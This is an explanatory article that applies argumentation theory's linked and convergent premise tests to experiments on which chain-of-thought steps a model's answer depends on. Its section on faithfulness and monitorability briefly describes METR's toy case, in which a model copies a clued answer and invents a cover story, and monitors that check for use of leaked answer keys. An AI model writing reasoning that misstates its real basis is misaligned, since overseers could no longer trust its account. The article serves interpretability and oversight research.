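# Measuring which steps carry a model's chain-of-thought conclusion

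## Chains of thought, premises and conclusions

A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its final answer. Suppose someone asks a model how much change a customer gets from a £50 note after buying three £12 tickets. The model may write that three tickets cost £36, then that 50 minus 36 is 14, and then answer "£14". Researchers divide chains into steps in different ways, but a step is usually a sentence or a short paragraph. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues, 2026) uses steps that roughly correspond to sentences.

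The method dates from around 2022. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, the models of that time did poorly on simple maths word problems, but much better when prompted to write out the intermediate steps. On many problems, just adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" helped. Developers have since begun to train models to reason at length before they answer or act. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) describe these "reasoning models" in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. The training mostly rewards the final answer, so it shapes the chain only indirectly, through the chain's contribution to rewarded answers.

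A finished chain of thought looks like an argument, with reasons, a "so" or "therefore", and a conclusion. The model may have reached its answer through those reasons, as readers naturally assume, but it may also have used only two steps out of ten, or had the answer before writing any of them. Argumentation theory, which studies how reasons support claims, distinguishes several ways that reasons can bear on one conclusion, usually by removing a reason and seeing what support remains. Researchers who study language models now do something similar with chains of thought, but they remove a step and check what the model then answers.

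### How a model uses its own text

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. It picks each token by processing all the text so far, which includes the question and everything it has already written. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier models, this text passes through a fixed stack of layers. An operation called attention lets the computation at one position use what the layers have produced at earlier positions. The stack outputs a token, which is added to the text, and the process repeats on the longer input.

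Within the network, information moves only up through the layers and forward through the text. As Korbak and colleagues point out, a result from an upper layer can therefore get back to the bottom only if the model writes it down. Once the model has written "36", the next pass starts with 36 as an input and has every layer available for the subtraction. Without the written 36, the multiplication and the subtraction both have to fit into one pass. A fixed number of layers can perform only so many operations in a row, and *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, treats this limit as the main bottleneck on reasoning that a model does not write out. So the chain serves as working memory, and a problem that needs enough sequential operations forces some of the reasoning into the text.

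A large model can very likely calculate the cost of three £12 tickets without writing anything. The question also stays in the input while the model writes its answer, so the model can attend to it as easily as to the steps in the chain. According to Pan and colleagues, models often follow the written procedure while also trying a shortcut straight from the question, and the two combine in the later layers.

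The blogger nostalgebraist, in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024; "CoT" is short for chain of thought), describes two possible causal diagrams. In one, the question leads to the chain, which leads to the answer (question → chain → answer). In the other, unwritten reasoning produces both the chain and the answer (chain ← reasoning → answer). One would expect the second when a question is easy, because the model has worked out the answer after a single pass, and the chain and the answer both express it. Such a chain could be a perfectly accurate record of the reasoning, and the model would still give the same answer without it.

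### Premises and how they combine

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* defines an argument as having premises that offer support to a conclusion. When there are two or more premises, it matters how they combine.

Linked premises support a conclusion only when taken together. *Linked Argumentation*, a reference entry from the French linguistics laboratory ICAR, gives the example that it rained and the temperature is below zero, so there should be black ice on the road. Rain alone would only make the road wet, and the road may be dry in freezing weather.

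Convergent premises each support the conclusion separately. For example, in the argument "Peter is smart and likable, so he will be a great negotiator," either quality alone is a reason to think Peter will negotiate well.

In a serial argument, the conclusion of one inference becomes a premise of the next. *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays* (Stab and Gurevych, 2016) includes a serial argument in a sample essay on cloning: cloned organs can come from the patient's own stem cells, so they will match the patient's blood group and tissue, so cloning will benefit people who need transplants.

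Real arguments mix these patterns. The ticket sum is serial because its second step uses the result of the first. The second step also has linked premises, since "14" follows from the £36 and the £50 together. The £50 comes from the question, so a premise that the conclusion needs may lie outside the chain.

The vocabulary comes from logic textbooks. Hitchcock (2014), in *The Linked-Convergent Distinction*, traces "convergent" and "serial" to Monroe Beardsley in 1950 and "linked" to Stephen Thomas in 1977. He also makes two points that matter when applying the terms to a model. First, a group of premises can converge on a conclusion just as a single premise can, so a convergent argument may contain several groups of linked premises. Second, a convergent reason must be relevant by itself but need not be sufficient by itself, as when Peter's charm counts towards the conclusion without settling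 it.

Logicians call an argument with a missing part an enthymeme. Lander University's *Enthymemes* describes the missing statement as "implied but not declared". For example, "It rained, so there should be black ice" looks like a bad argument until one adds, as ICAR does, that temperatures often drop below zero at this time of year. A listener who knows the season supplies this premise without noticing. Language models also have a great deal of background knowledge with which to fill in missing premises. If the question mentions January in Oslo, deleting the sentence about the temperature may not remove anything the model needed.

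Argument structure is still hard to identify from a text. ICAR's *Convergent — Linked — Serial* notes that arguments in ordinary language run into one another and seldom come in clean segments. Theorists also disagree about how to identify linked premises, a problem that *Identifying Linked and Convergent Argument Structures* (Yu and Zenker, 2022) calls unsolved. Language models add a further difficulty because we can't assume they have the intentions that, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, give an argument its structure. On that account, a reasoner must intend some statements to support another, and the word "therefore" does not guarantee that an argument is present. Calling two steps of a chain linked describes how a competent reader would understand the text, and doesn't establish how the model used those steps.

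### Intervention, necessity and sufficiency

Reading a chain of thought cannot show whether the answer depends on it, because both of nostalgebraist's diagrams are compatible with the same chain followed by the same answer. Finding a step's content inside the network is not enough either, because, as Pan and colleagues note, this shows only that the information is present. The information might play no part in producing the answer.

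An intervention, which changes one thing deliberately and keeps everything else the same, can distinguish the diagrams. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* surveys the familiar idea behind this, that a cause is something one can manipulate to change its effect. If an experimenter changes the chain but not the question, and the answer changes, then the answer depended on the chain. The experimenter can delete a step, replace it with a false one, cut the chain short and require an immediate answer, or have the model generate a step again. Because a model's output can vary between runs, a careful experimenter repeats the intervention and compares how often each answer appears with and without it.

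Two quantities come out of such tests. The necessity of a step is how much the answer changes when that step alone disappears. The sufficiency of a set of steps is how reliably the model gives its original answer from the question and those steps only. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, use the simplest version of each: they remove one sentence and check whether the answer changes, then present one sentence by itself and check whether the answer comes back. Nikankin and colleagues define sufficiency for a set T of any size:

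Sufficiency(T) = (number of completions that reach the correct answer) / K

Here the model receives the question, the steps in T and a phrase that prompts it to answer immediately. K, the number of completions sampled, is five. The completions are scored against the correct answer, which is also the model's original answer because only chains that ended in a correct answer are kept.

A whole chain can also be necessary. Nikankin and colleagues count a chain as necessary if the model gets the problem wrong in at least four out of five tries when it has to answer without one. A chain can be necessary even if no single step is. If two steps are each enough to secure the answer, deleting either one changes nothing, but deleting the chain removes both. In the simplest linked case, by contrast, every step is necessary and none is sufficient.

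Interventions have their own drawback, because the model has to answer after text it did not write. *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* compares this to a machine that takes control of a person's voice. An experimenter asks which language people mostly speak in Paris, and the machine makes the person say that everyone in France speaks Italian, then lets them choose the last word of the answer. A person who says "French" has good reason to ignore what the machine made them say. A model that ignores a planted error may be doing something similar, so the result is weak evidence about how it would have used a true step.

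### Faithfulness and monitorability

Faithfulness is how far the written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, take the idea from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), who defined it as alignment between an explanation and the model's true reasoning process. For a single step to be faithful, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, require that the network's internal activity encode what the step states and that this encoding contribute causally to the output.

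Dependence on the chain is a different property, as the two diagrams show. When unwritten reasoning produces both the chain and the answer, the chain can be an accurate account even though the answer does not depend on it. Conversely, a model could write a chain that appears to argue for A from B, while a signal hidden in the wording actually leads the model to A. The answer would then depend on the text, but a reader would be misled about the reason. Zaman and Srivastava also distinguish omission from misrepresentation. A few sentences describing a computation spread across a whole network will always leave things out, but what they include may still be accurate.

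Monitorability is how well an observer can predict a stated property of the model's behaviour, here from its written reasoning. The observer may be a person or another model, and the property might be whether the model took its answer from a leaked answer key. Li and colleagues define monitorability relative to a given class of monitors, which must detect the property more accurately than a baseline on unseen cases. The same chain can therefore be monitorable for an expert but not for a small model.

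*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives a toy case in which a chain has one of the two properties but not the other. A model faces a problem too hard for it, along with a clue that the answer is 7 + 8 * 2. In the imagined chain, the model fails at the problem, mentions a dream about multiplying 8 by 2 to get 16, returns to the problem, wonders what 16 plus 7 is, and ends with 23. The dream never happened, so the chain misstates where the sum came from, and METR counts it as unfaithful on a strict definition. It passes a more relaxed definition because it includes every major step of the calculation. An observer can still easily tell whether the model solved the problem honestly, because the arithmetic has nothing to do with the problem and leads straight to the answer. The reverse can also happen, since a monitor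 may fail to correctly judge a chain that the model needs.

### The same text, different dependence

Three models could write the same black-ice chain: it rained, the temperature is below zero, so there will be black ice. A reader would call the premises linked in all three. The first model uses both premises and stops predicting ice if either sentence is removed. The second infers the freezing temperature from the mention of January in the question, so it needs only the sentence about rain. The third model's answer was already fixed before it wrote the chain. Because the chains are identical, we can tell the models apart only by intervening.

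Even then the result needs interpreting. If an experimenter deletes a step and the answer doesn't change, the model may have ignored the step, or it may have had another way to reach the same answer. Argumentation theorists know this problem from refutation. A critic can refute a linked argument by knocking out one premise, but has to deal with each reason separately in a convergent one, a contrast that ICAR credits to Douglas Walton. An experimenter who removes steps one at a time is like a critic who assumes that every argument is linked. The theory of argument structure might therefore help by suggesting which steps to remove together or how to interpret a deletion that changes nothing. But the theory describes the text, and it takes experiments to find out how often the text's structure matches the way the model depends on its steps.

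## How argumentation theory tells linked from convergent premises

In an example from a logic textbook by Stephen Thomas, we conclude that a man has been swimming because his swimming suit is wet, his hair is plastered down and he has swimming goggles on. Theorists still argue over this example, usually in a shorter version without the goggles. Most readers would call it convergent, since each clue seems to count separately. The argument becomes linked if its only premises are that his suit is wet and that a wet suit implies its wearer has been swimming. The second premise explains why the wet suit matters, but we can't use it to conclude anything about this man without the first.

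Monroe Beardsley introduced the term "convergent" in a 1950 textbook but had no name for the contrasting case. Later editions of his book first neglected convergence and then dropped it. Thomas revived the term and added "linked". He dated this to a 1973 edition of his own textbook, and Yu and Zenker give the same date, but Hitchcock reports in *The Linked-Convergent Distinction* that he could find no copy from before 1977.

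Textbooks usually explain linked premises as premises that work together, which doesn't fully distinguish them from convergent ones. A wet suit and plastered hair are convergent premises, yet together they make a stronger case than either does alone. Theorists have therefore looked for the difference in what happens when a premise fails.

### Walton's five tests

Douglas Walton collected five such tests in *Argument Structure* (1996), each for an argument with two premises. In four of them, the analyst supposes that one premise is false or suspends it (treats it as neither known to be true nor known to be false), then checks how much support the conclusion has left. The fifth compares how much the premises support the conclusion jointly and separately. The table applies all five to the wet suit and the plastered hair.

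| Test | The argument is linked if | Result for the suit and the hair |
|---|---|---|
| Falsity, no support | one false premise leaves no support | Convergent: with a dry suit, the hair is still some evidence |
| Falsity, insufficient support | one false premise leaves too little support | Linked, unless the hair is enough even with a dry suit |
| Suspension, no support | one suspended premise leaves no support | Convergent: the hair is some evidence whatever the state of the suit |
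| Suspension, insufficient support | one suspended premise leaves too little support | Depends on how much evidence is enough |
| Degree of support | the premises are much stronger together than separately | Depends on what counts as "much" |

The insufficient-support tests are less stable because two people who agree about everything in an argument can still classify it differently if they differ in how sure they need to be. As Yu and Zenker note, a shower also plasters hair down, so a careful judge might want both clues, which makes the argument linked. Someone deciding whether to offer the man a towel might accept either clue, which makes it convergent.

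The degree-of-support test has several versions. In Thomas's, an argument is linked if removing a premise weakens the support at all. The swimmer argument then comes out linked, along with almost any argument whose premises are all relevant. Robert Yanal, another textbook author, changed "weaker" to "much weaker" and supplied some arithmetic, which Goddu, in *Against the "Ordinary Summing" Test for Convergence*, writes as a formula. If p₁ is the probability of the conclusion given one premise and p₂ its probability given the other, then

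ordinary sum = p₁ + (1 − p₁) × p₂

In an ordinary sum, one premise removes part of the uncertainty about the conclusion, and the other removes part of what remains. Suppose the wet suit alone makes swimming 60% likely and the hair alone makes it 50% likely. The hair then removes half of the 40% uncertainty left by the suit, so the ordinary sum is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. On Yanal's test, the argument is convergent if the two clues together make swimming 80% likely, and linked if they make it 99% likely.

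Goddu argues that this test misclassifies even the standard examples that Yanal used to introduce the distinction. A further weakness is that the formula counts twice the chance that the conclusion is true regardless of the premises. Suppose half the people on a beach have been swimming, and the premises are that a certain man there is called Tom and that he was born on a Tuesday. Neither fact affects whether he has been swimming, so the probability that he has is 0.5 given either premise or both, but the ordinary sum is 0.75.

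Walton knew that the tests conflict, so he proposed weighing the degree-of-support test together with the argument's logical form, the arguer's wording and the context. But these can conflict too. Goddu (2007), in *Walton on Argument Structure*, considers a speaker who uses the form "if p then q; p; so q", which suggests linked premises, but presents them as two separate reasons. Walton's answer is to ask what the speaker is committed to defending. Goddu replies that the form may commit the speaker to defending both premises while the wording commits them to defending only one, so the conflict remains. Walton lists the kinds of evidence to weigh but gives no rule for deciding such cases.

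### Vorobej's model and the TRUE test

With the goggles back in the argument, there are three clues, and the analyst can either look at each one by itself or remove one and look at the two that remain. This choice does not arise with two premises. *The TRUE Test of Linkage* (Vorobej, 1994) presents a general model that covers both approaches.

In the model's first stage, a "tinkering function" turns the original set of premises into a collection of altered sets. In the second, the analyst checks whether the altered sets have a given relation to the conclusion, such as being irrelevant to it. A strong test for linkage requires every altered set to have that relation, while a weak test requires only one.

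For the suit (S), the hair (H) and the goggles (G), the two ways of tinkering give:

- isolation: {S}, {H}, {G}
- elimination: {H, G}, {S, G}, {S, H}

With only two premises, isolation and elimination produce the same sets. Vorobej thinks most existing tests mistakenly use isolation. In his view, calling an argument linked is meant to show that it has a weak link, a premise whose loss would badly damage the whole case. Critics normally attack one premise while leaving the others in place, so the test should also remove one premise and keep the others.

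His example is an argument with twenty-six premises. Queen Anne is rich, Queen Beatrix is rich, and so on through the alphabet to Queen Zenobia, so all queens are rich. One rich queen is much weaker evidence than twenty-six, so an isolation test that compares strengths classifies the argument as linked. But if a critic removes one premise, twenty-five still support the conclusion. An argument for buying a car works similarly. The car is cheaper than its competitors, has the best ride and the best warranty, and is the safest on the market. Each reason alone is much weaker than all four together, but any three still support buying the car.

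The critic has only removed a queen from the list, without showing that she is poor. If Beatrix turns out to be poor, then it is false that all queens are rich, however many others are rich. Hitchcock (2015), in *Freeman's Syntactic Criterion for Linkage*, counts such generalisations as intuitively linked for this reason, while Vorobej counts them as convergent. Hitchcock supposes that a premise is refuted, whereas Vorobej supposes that it is merely unavailable as evidence.

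Vorobej's own test uses elimination and three types of support. Support is maximal if the premises prove the conclusion, intermediate if they support it without proving it, and null if they give it no support. An argument is linked on the TRUE test (short for "Type Reduction Upon Elimination") if it meets three conditions:

1. It has at least two premises.
2. Together they give the conclusion maximal or intermediate support.
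3. Removing at least one of them lowers the type of support.

An argument that meets the first two conditions but not the third is convergent. The swimmer argument is convergent because all three clues together give intermediate support, and so do any two of them. The version with the implication is linked, since the wet suit is only evidence for the conclusion until the implication is added, which makes it proof. An argument whose premises are all irrelevant fails the second condition, so it is neither linked nor convergent. Vorobej regards this as an advantage, because such an argument gives no support and so has no support structure to describe.

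Most valid arguments are linked on this test, because a proof usually fails when it loses a premise. The exceptions include valid arguments with separate groups of premises that each entail the conclusion. For example, four premises might support the conclusion that Tom can swim: everyone in the club can swim, Tom is in the club, every lifeguard can swim, and Tom is a lifeguard. If either premise about the club is removed, the two about lifeguards still prove the conclusion, and vice versa. Removing any one premise therefore leaves maximal support, so the argument is convergent. The premises within each group still depend on each other, but this only shows when a premise is removed from each group at the same time.

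Vorobej allows only one other exception, an argument whose conclusion is necessarily true, but there is at least one more. An example is an argument with three premises, that Ann voted yes, that Ben voted yes and that Cat voted yes, and the conclusion that at least two of them voted yes. Any two of the premises prove the conclusion, but no single one does. Removing one leaves the support maximal, so the argument is convergent on the TRUE test, even though the premises can't be divided into separate groups that each prove the conclusion.

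Groups that share a premise give the opposite result. Hitchcock discusses an example by Bassham: if Fred is an uncle or a father, then he is male; he is an uncle; he is a father; so he is male. Judged by its form alone, the argument remains valid without "uncle" or without "father", but not without the conditional that both depend on. It is therefore linked on the TRUE test, which requires only that removing at least one premise weakens the argument, even if other premises are dispensable.

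The premises of arguments of this form are also hard to sort into separate reasons. Three premises can be grouped in five ways: all together, all apart, or any one of them apart from the other two. None of the five fits Fred's case, because the conditional belongs with both "uncle" and "father", but those two do not belong with each other. Goddu concludes that a workable test would have to let one premise belong to several groups. In his harder case, ten thousand observed black ravens support a prediction about the next one. If the argument still works after removing one observation but not two, an enormous number of overlapping groups would count as linked.

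The TRUE test has limits. It sorts support into only three types, so a large change in support may not affect the result. If the swimmer's three clues made swimming 95% likely and removing the goggles clue cut that to 20%, the support would be intermediate before and after, and the argument would still be convergent. Vorobej accepts that finer grades would make more arguments linked. He also admits that the result can depend on how one divides the text into premises, since an argument by analogy may be linked when its evidence is in two sentences and convergent when the same evidence is spread over ten. The test also conflicts with some intuitions. The philosopher David Conway thought it obvious that "Nadine lays eggs" and "Nadine suckles her young" are linked as reasons to call Nadine a platypus, but the TRUE test classifies them as convergent.

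### Freeman's criterion and Goddu's objections

James Freeman distinguishes linked from convergent premises by relevance instead of strength, asking whether each premise is relevant to the conclusion by itself. He imagines a challenger who repeatedly questions the arguer. If the challenger asks "Can you give me another reason?", the premise given in reply is convergent with what came before, like the swimmer's plastered hair. A reply to "Why is that relevant?" is linked to the premise before it, as when the arguer adds that a wet suit implies swimming.

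By 2011 Freeman had turned this into a criterion about rules of inference, which Hitchcock examines in detail. Premises are linked if the rule that the arguer relies on contains a "mediating element", a variable that appears in at least two of the rule's premises but not in its conclusion. Petersen is a Swede and most Swedes are not Catholic, so Petersen is probably not Catholic. The rule here is:

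from "x is an S" and "most S's are P", infer "x is probably P"

S appears in both premises but not in the conclusion, so the premises are linked. The rule for the swimmer would have the premises "x's suit is wet" and "x's hair is plastered down" and the conclusion "x has been swimming". Its only variable, x, also appears in the conclusion, so the argument is convergent.

This criterion gives sensible results for bad arguments, which have little strength for other tests to measure. The argument "if p then q; q; so p" is a fallacy, but its premises are clearly meant to fit together, with q as the mediating element. But the inference from P and Q to "P and Q" has no mediating element, so Freeman has to call it convergent, even though refuting either premise refutes the conclusion. The criterion also depends on knowing which rule the arguer used. The argument about Fred is linked if it uses a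 single rule with three premises, and convergent if it uses one rule for uncles and another for fathers. Hitchcock recommends the convergent reading in such cases, so that nobody takes the argument to be refuted just because Fred has no children.

Goddu (2006), in *Against Making The Linked-Convergent Distinction*, had already attacked an earlier version, in which Freeman expected the test by rules and the test by suspension to agree. The premises about the wet suit and the plastered hair form a standard valid argument if one adds a third premise, that either those two are not both true or the man has been swimming. The test by rules then counts the three premises as linked. The test by suspension does not, because the plastered hair is still evidence of swimming when the other two premises are suspended. One can add such a premise to any convergent argument. Freeman's 2011 account answers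 this objection because it makes the rule decisive and keeps suspension only as a rough guide for students.

More broadly, Goddu questions what the distinction is for. Freeman and Walton both say that critics can use it to judge whether refuting one premise will be enough. Goddu replies with an argument about a die drawn from a collection. Its premises are that the die is red and that it shows an odd number, and its conclusion is that the die is a cube. He describes the blue dice in the collection as cubes, but then the odd number alone would establish the conclusion. The example works as he intends if the blue dice are four-sided and numbered 1 to 4.

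Which premises a critic needs to refute depends on the dice in the collection, even when the argument's wording stays the same. Suppose the collection holds eight red four-sided dice with only even numbers, one red cube and eight of the blue dice. Only a cube can be both red and odd, so the two premises together prove the conclusion. Each alone makes a cube only one-ninth likely, so the critic needs to refute just one. Now suppose there are eight red cubes, one red four-sided die with even numbers and one blue die. Each premise alone makes a cube eight-ninths likely. If that is enough to support the conclusion, the critic has to refute both. With ten blue dice instead of one, redness still makes a cube eight-ninths likely, but an odd number makes it less than half likely, so the critic should attack the premise that the die is red.

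Hitchcock answers the counterexample on Freeman's behalf. The die argument has no mediating element, so it is convergent, and Freeman's claim that form determines what a critic must refute covers only linked premises. This saves Freeman's criterion, but a critic who reads "convergent" as a warning that one refutation won't be enough will still be misled, because one is enough in the first collection.

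Goddu's 2007 paper also sets out a ten-step procedure for evaluating arguments without sorting premises into linked and convergent. The analyst checks whether the whole set of premises gives enough support, removes any unacceptable premises, and checks again. Vorobej would say that a critic who knows about a weak link knows where to start. Goddu allows that a map of which premises are sufficient might help with that, but doubts that it would be worth the work of making it when there are many premises. Neither measures how much work the map takes, so this part of the dispute is still open.

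### Judging strength before structure

Analysts are supposed to work out how an argument fits together before they judge how good it is. Yu and Zenker object that the standard tests reverse this order, since deciding whether enough support is left after suspending a premise requires first judging the strength of the remaining premises. The tests also presuppose that those remaining premises are acceptable. Yu (2025), in *The Argument Scheme-based Approach to Argument Structure*, illustrates this with an argument whose two premises are both false: an air conditioner is better than a fan because it is cheaper and easier to install. The premises look like separate reasons, but if false premises give no support, suspending either one leaves the conclusion with none, and the tests classify the argument as linked.

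Vorobej answered an early form of the objection in 1994. He argued that evaluation has many stages and that a judgement made at one stage can guide the next. If the TRUE test shows that an argument has a weak link, the critic can concentrate on whether that premise is acceptable. This defends the test's usefulness well, but it gives up the idea that structure comes before evaluation, which Yu and Zenker want to keep.

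They also find an inconsistency. If premises are convergent because each is sufficient by itself, and linked because neither is, then the wet suit is sufficient when it is convergent with the plastered hair but insufficient when it is linked with the implication. Assuming that readers of the convergent version silently supply the implication doesn't remove the inconsistency. If analysts may supply missing premises, they may supply this one in the linked version too, which makes the wet suit sufficient there as well.

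The TRUE test avoids this problem, though Yu and Zenker do not discuss it. On that test, the wet suit alone gives intermediate support in both arguments. Adding the hair leaves the support intermediate, while adding the implication makes it maximal, so only the second argument can lose a type of support. Yu describes another inconsistency, which arises when one premise is sufficient and the other is not. The result then depends on which premise the analyst suspends. Vorobej's model also resolves this inconsistency, because a test has to specify whether every removal must reduce support or one such removal is enough.

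Hitchcock is more radical in *The Linked-Convergent Distinction*. He thinks the distinction applies first to ways in which premises support a conclusion, and only secondarily to arguments. An analyst can classify an actual text more or less reasonably, but there may be "no fact of the matter" about which class is right. He therefore considers it futile to define linkage by what happens when a premise fails, and he counts the TRUE test among such attempts. One of his examples adds the premise that Mars is an asteroid to a sound argument that there is no life there. The support is linked, yet the false premise does no harm. This counts against the simple rule that refuting any linked premise refutes the argument, but not against the TRUE test, which allows for idle premises.

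Another of his examples shows that discrediting a premise can weaken an argument more than leaving it out. The argument concludes that doctors should not deceive patients about their condition. Its first premise is that everyone would agree on reflection that publicly allowing such deception would have worse consequences than forbidding it. Its second is the general principle that breaking the rule against deception is not justified when everyone would agree on this. If a reader doubts the principle, the argument gives weak support at best, though the same reader might have found the support moderate if the arguer had never mentioned the principle.

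Yu's 2025 proposal is meant to restore the order that the older tests reverse. It uses argument schemes, which are common patterns of reasoning such as arguing from a sign or from an expert's opinion. An argument is linked if it can fit only one scheme, and only once, and convergent if it can fit several schemes or the same one several times. The wet suit and the plastered hair can each serve as a sign of swimming, so the scheme applies twice and the argument is convergent. When the premises are the wet suit and the implication, the first is the sign and the second states that it is a sign, so the scheme applies once and the argument is linked. The wet suit is a sign in both cases, which removes the inconsistency.

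The count is the same whether the premises are true or false, so the air conditioner example isn't a problem. The count also doesn't depend on how many sentences the arguer uses. An argument for buying Coca-Cola's shares because Warren Buffett, an expert on investing, recommends them is a single instance of argument from expert opinion, even when someone spreads it over four premises.

Yu admits that schemes overlap and that theorists disagree about the boundaries of some, but argues that the choice of label doesn't change the number of instances. That is plausible when two labels could fit the same inference, but less clear when several premises could count as one instance or many, as with the twenty-six queens, who could be a single sample or twenty-six separate examples. Yu settles such cases by stipulating that an argument is convergent whenever a scheme can apply more than once.

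Without strength, the classification also no longer predicts what happens when a premise fails. If redness and an odd number each count as a sign that a die is a cube, Goddu's argument is convergent by Yu's count for every collection of dice. That includes the collection where losing either premise lowers the probability of the conclusion from 1 to 1/9.

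## One short chain of thought put through every test

Most tests from argumentation theory can be turned into experiments by counting how often a model still gives its original answer, rather than by estimating how much support a conclusion has left.

| With an argument, an analyst | With a chain of thought, an experimenter |
|---|---|
| suspends a premise | deletes a step (deletion) |
| supposes that a premise is false | replaces a step with a false one (corruption) |
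| isolates one premise | keeps one step and deletes all the others |
| eliminates one premise | leaves one step out and keeps all the others |

Leaving out one step is both a suspension and an elimination, because "suspension" describes what happens to a premise and "elimination" describes which premises remain.

The experiments match the argument tests imperfectly. An analyst who suspends a premise stops relying on it, but a model may fill in a deleted step from the question, as with January and the black ice. Two common experiments, truncation and resampling, have no counterpart among the argument tests. Truncation cuts the chain short, so its results depend on the order of the steps, while the premises of an argument have no set order. In resampling, the model writes a new step and continues from there, whereas an analyst leaves the rest of the argument as it was.

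The translation as a whole is a synthesis, not an established method, but several of its parts have precedents. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) uses interventions to estimate which steps are necessary and sufficient, then prunes chains down to those steps. The closest precedent is *SPRM* (Bao, Ip and colleagues, 2026), which treats the steps of a chain as players in a cooperative game, with the correct answer as their shared payoff, in order to train a model that scores reasoning steps.

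### Two routes to nineteen

Hexadecimal is a way of writing numbers in base 16, and binary writes them in base 2, with digits called bits. Suppose someone asks a model how many bits the hexadecimal number 66666 needs, and the model writes four steps before answering "19":

- **A1:** The leading digit, 6, is 110 in binary, so it takes three bits.
- **A2:** The other four digits take four bits each.
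- **B1:** In decimal, the number is 419,430.
- **B2:** Numbers from 2^18 to 2^19 − 1 (262,144 to 524,287) have 19 bits.

Steps A1 and A2 give 3 + 4 × 4 = 19. Steps B1 and B2 also give 19, because 419,430 falls within the range. Each pair is a route, a group of linked steps that is enough for the answer by itself. The argument that Tom can swim because of his club and because he is a lifeguard also has two routes to its conclusion. The chain here is invented, but researchers have also studied a real model's chain on this question.

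Imagine an ideal reader that can add and compare numbers but knows nothing else about binary or hexadecimal beyond what is in the question and the steps it receives. It gives no answer if it can't derive one from them. For any set of steps S, let v(S) be the probability that the reader, given the question and S, returns the original answer, 19. For this reader, v(S) is 1 if S contains a complete route and 0 otherwise.

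| Steps left in the chain | v(S) |
|---|---|
| All four | 1 |
| Any three | 1 |
| A1 and A2 | 1 |
| B1 and B2 | 1 |
| One step from each route | 0 |
| Any one step | 0 |
| None | 0 |

Deleting one step at a time never changes the answer, so every step has a necessity of zero. Keeping one step at a time doesn't help either, because no single step is sufficient. The answer is overdetermined. The reader needs the chain but no particular step in it, and an experimenter can discover this only by deleting a step from each route at the same time.

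Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge that single-step deletion would make a model with redundant routes look as if its reasoning were decorative. They argue that if a model has k independent routes, deleting a step disrupts at most 1/k of them, so necessity should be at most 1/k. The ideal reader satisfies this bound, but with two routes its necessity is 0, well below 1/2. Disrupting one route doesn't affect this reader's conclusion while another is intact, so its necessity would also be 0 with three routes or ten. We therefore can't infer the number of routes from low necessity.

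Real chains raise the same problem. Nikankin and colleagues tried deleting or altering single steps and got negative results, which they attribute to models recovering the answer from other steps. This is one reason they then tested whole sets of steps. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) reports that more than 90% of single steps in four models' solutions to competition maths problems can be removed without changing the answer a judge produces from the rest. Some of those steps may belong to parallel routes like the ones above, and others may be padding.

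Testing pairs would help to tell them apart, but a chain of 100 steps has 4,950 pairs, and deleting any two steps won't change an answer that has three routes. Testing every set of three would mean trying 161,700 combinations. An experimenter who can identify the routes from the text has far fewer to try.

### Interactions and Shapley values

An interaction measures whether two steps contribute more together than separately. For steps i and j, and a set S that contains neither, it is

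interaction = v(S + i + j) − v(S + i) − v(S + j) + v(S)

A positive interaction means that the steps need each other, and a negative one means that they can replace each other. For A1 and B1 in the full chain, S contains A2 and B2. The reader answers 19 when either or both steps are added to S, but can't answer when neither is. The interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, and the same holds for any step from route A with any step from route B.

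For A1 and A2 in the full chain, S contains the whole of route B, so the reader answers 19 in all four cases. The interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0, which doesn't reveal that the steps are linked. If either step of route B is removed, the interaction becomes 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1. An experimenter looking for linked steps therefore has to disable the other routes first.

Computer scientists often describe these patterns as AND (∧) and OR (∨). Si, Zhao and colleagues (2024) write a linked argument as P₁ ∧ P₂ → C and a convergent one as P₁ ∨ P₂ → C in *CHECKWHY*, a dataset for checking causal claims. The chain about hexadecimal combines the two patterns as (A1 ∧ A2) ∨ (B1 ∧ B2) → 19.

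*Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023) measures AND relationships in neural networks with a quantity called the Harsanyi dividend. A set's dividend is v for that set minus the dividends of all its smaller subsets. In the example, the pairs {A1, A2} and {B1, B2} each have a dividend of +1. The full set has a dividend of −1, so that the answer isn't counted twice, once for each route. Every other set has a dividend of 0.

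The sign is negative across routes because, with A2 and B2 in place, the reader needs only A1 or B1, and so loses the answer only if both are missing. *Quantifying In-Context Reasoning Effects and Memorization Effects in LLMs* (2024) proves in general that an OR interaction is an AND interaction with presence and absence swapped and the sign reversed.

Bao and colleagues use the same interaction formula, with S as all the other steps. They train a small network to predict from a chain whether its answer is correct, then blank out a step's numerical representation in that network rather than delete text from the reasoning model's input. They also ignore negative interactions, because these might penalise later steps repeatedly for the same early mistake. That may be sensible for training, but it discards the evidence that there are two routes. If their network behaved like the ideal reader,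 removing any one step would have no effect, and the full chain would have no positive interactions. Their consistency filter, which requires a nonzero effect, would then drop the credit labels for all four steps.

The Shapley value divides the credit for an outcome among its contributors. A step's Shapley value is the average rise in v when that step is added, taken over every order in which the steps can be added one at a time. Four steps can be added in 24 orders. In each order, exactly one step completes the first full route and raises v from 0 to 1. Each step does this in six orders, so each has a Shapley value of 6/24, or 1/4. The four values add up to 1, the difference in v between the whole chain and no steps.

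This is better than giving every step zero credit, but it doesn't show how the steps combine. Each step would also have a Shapley value of 1/4 if the reader needed all four steps, or if any one step were enough. Shapley values alone therefore can't distinguish linked from convergent steps, but interactions can.

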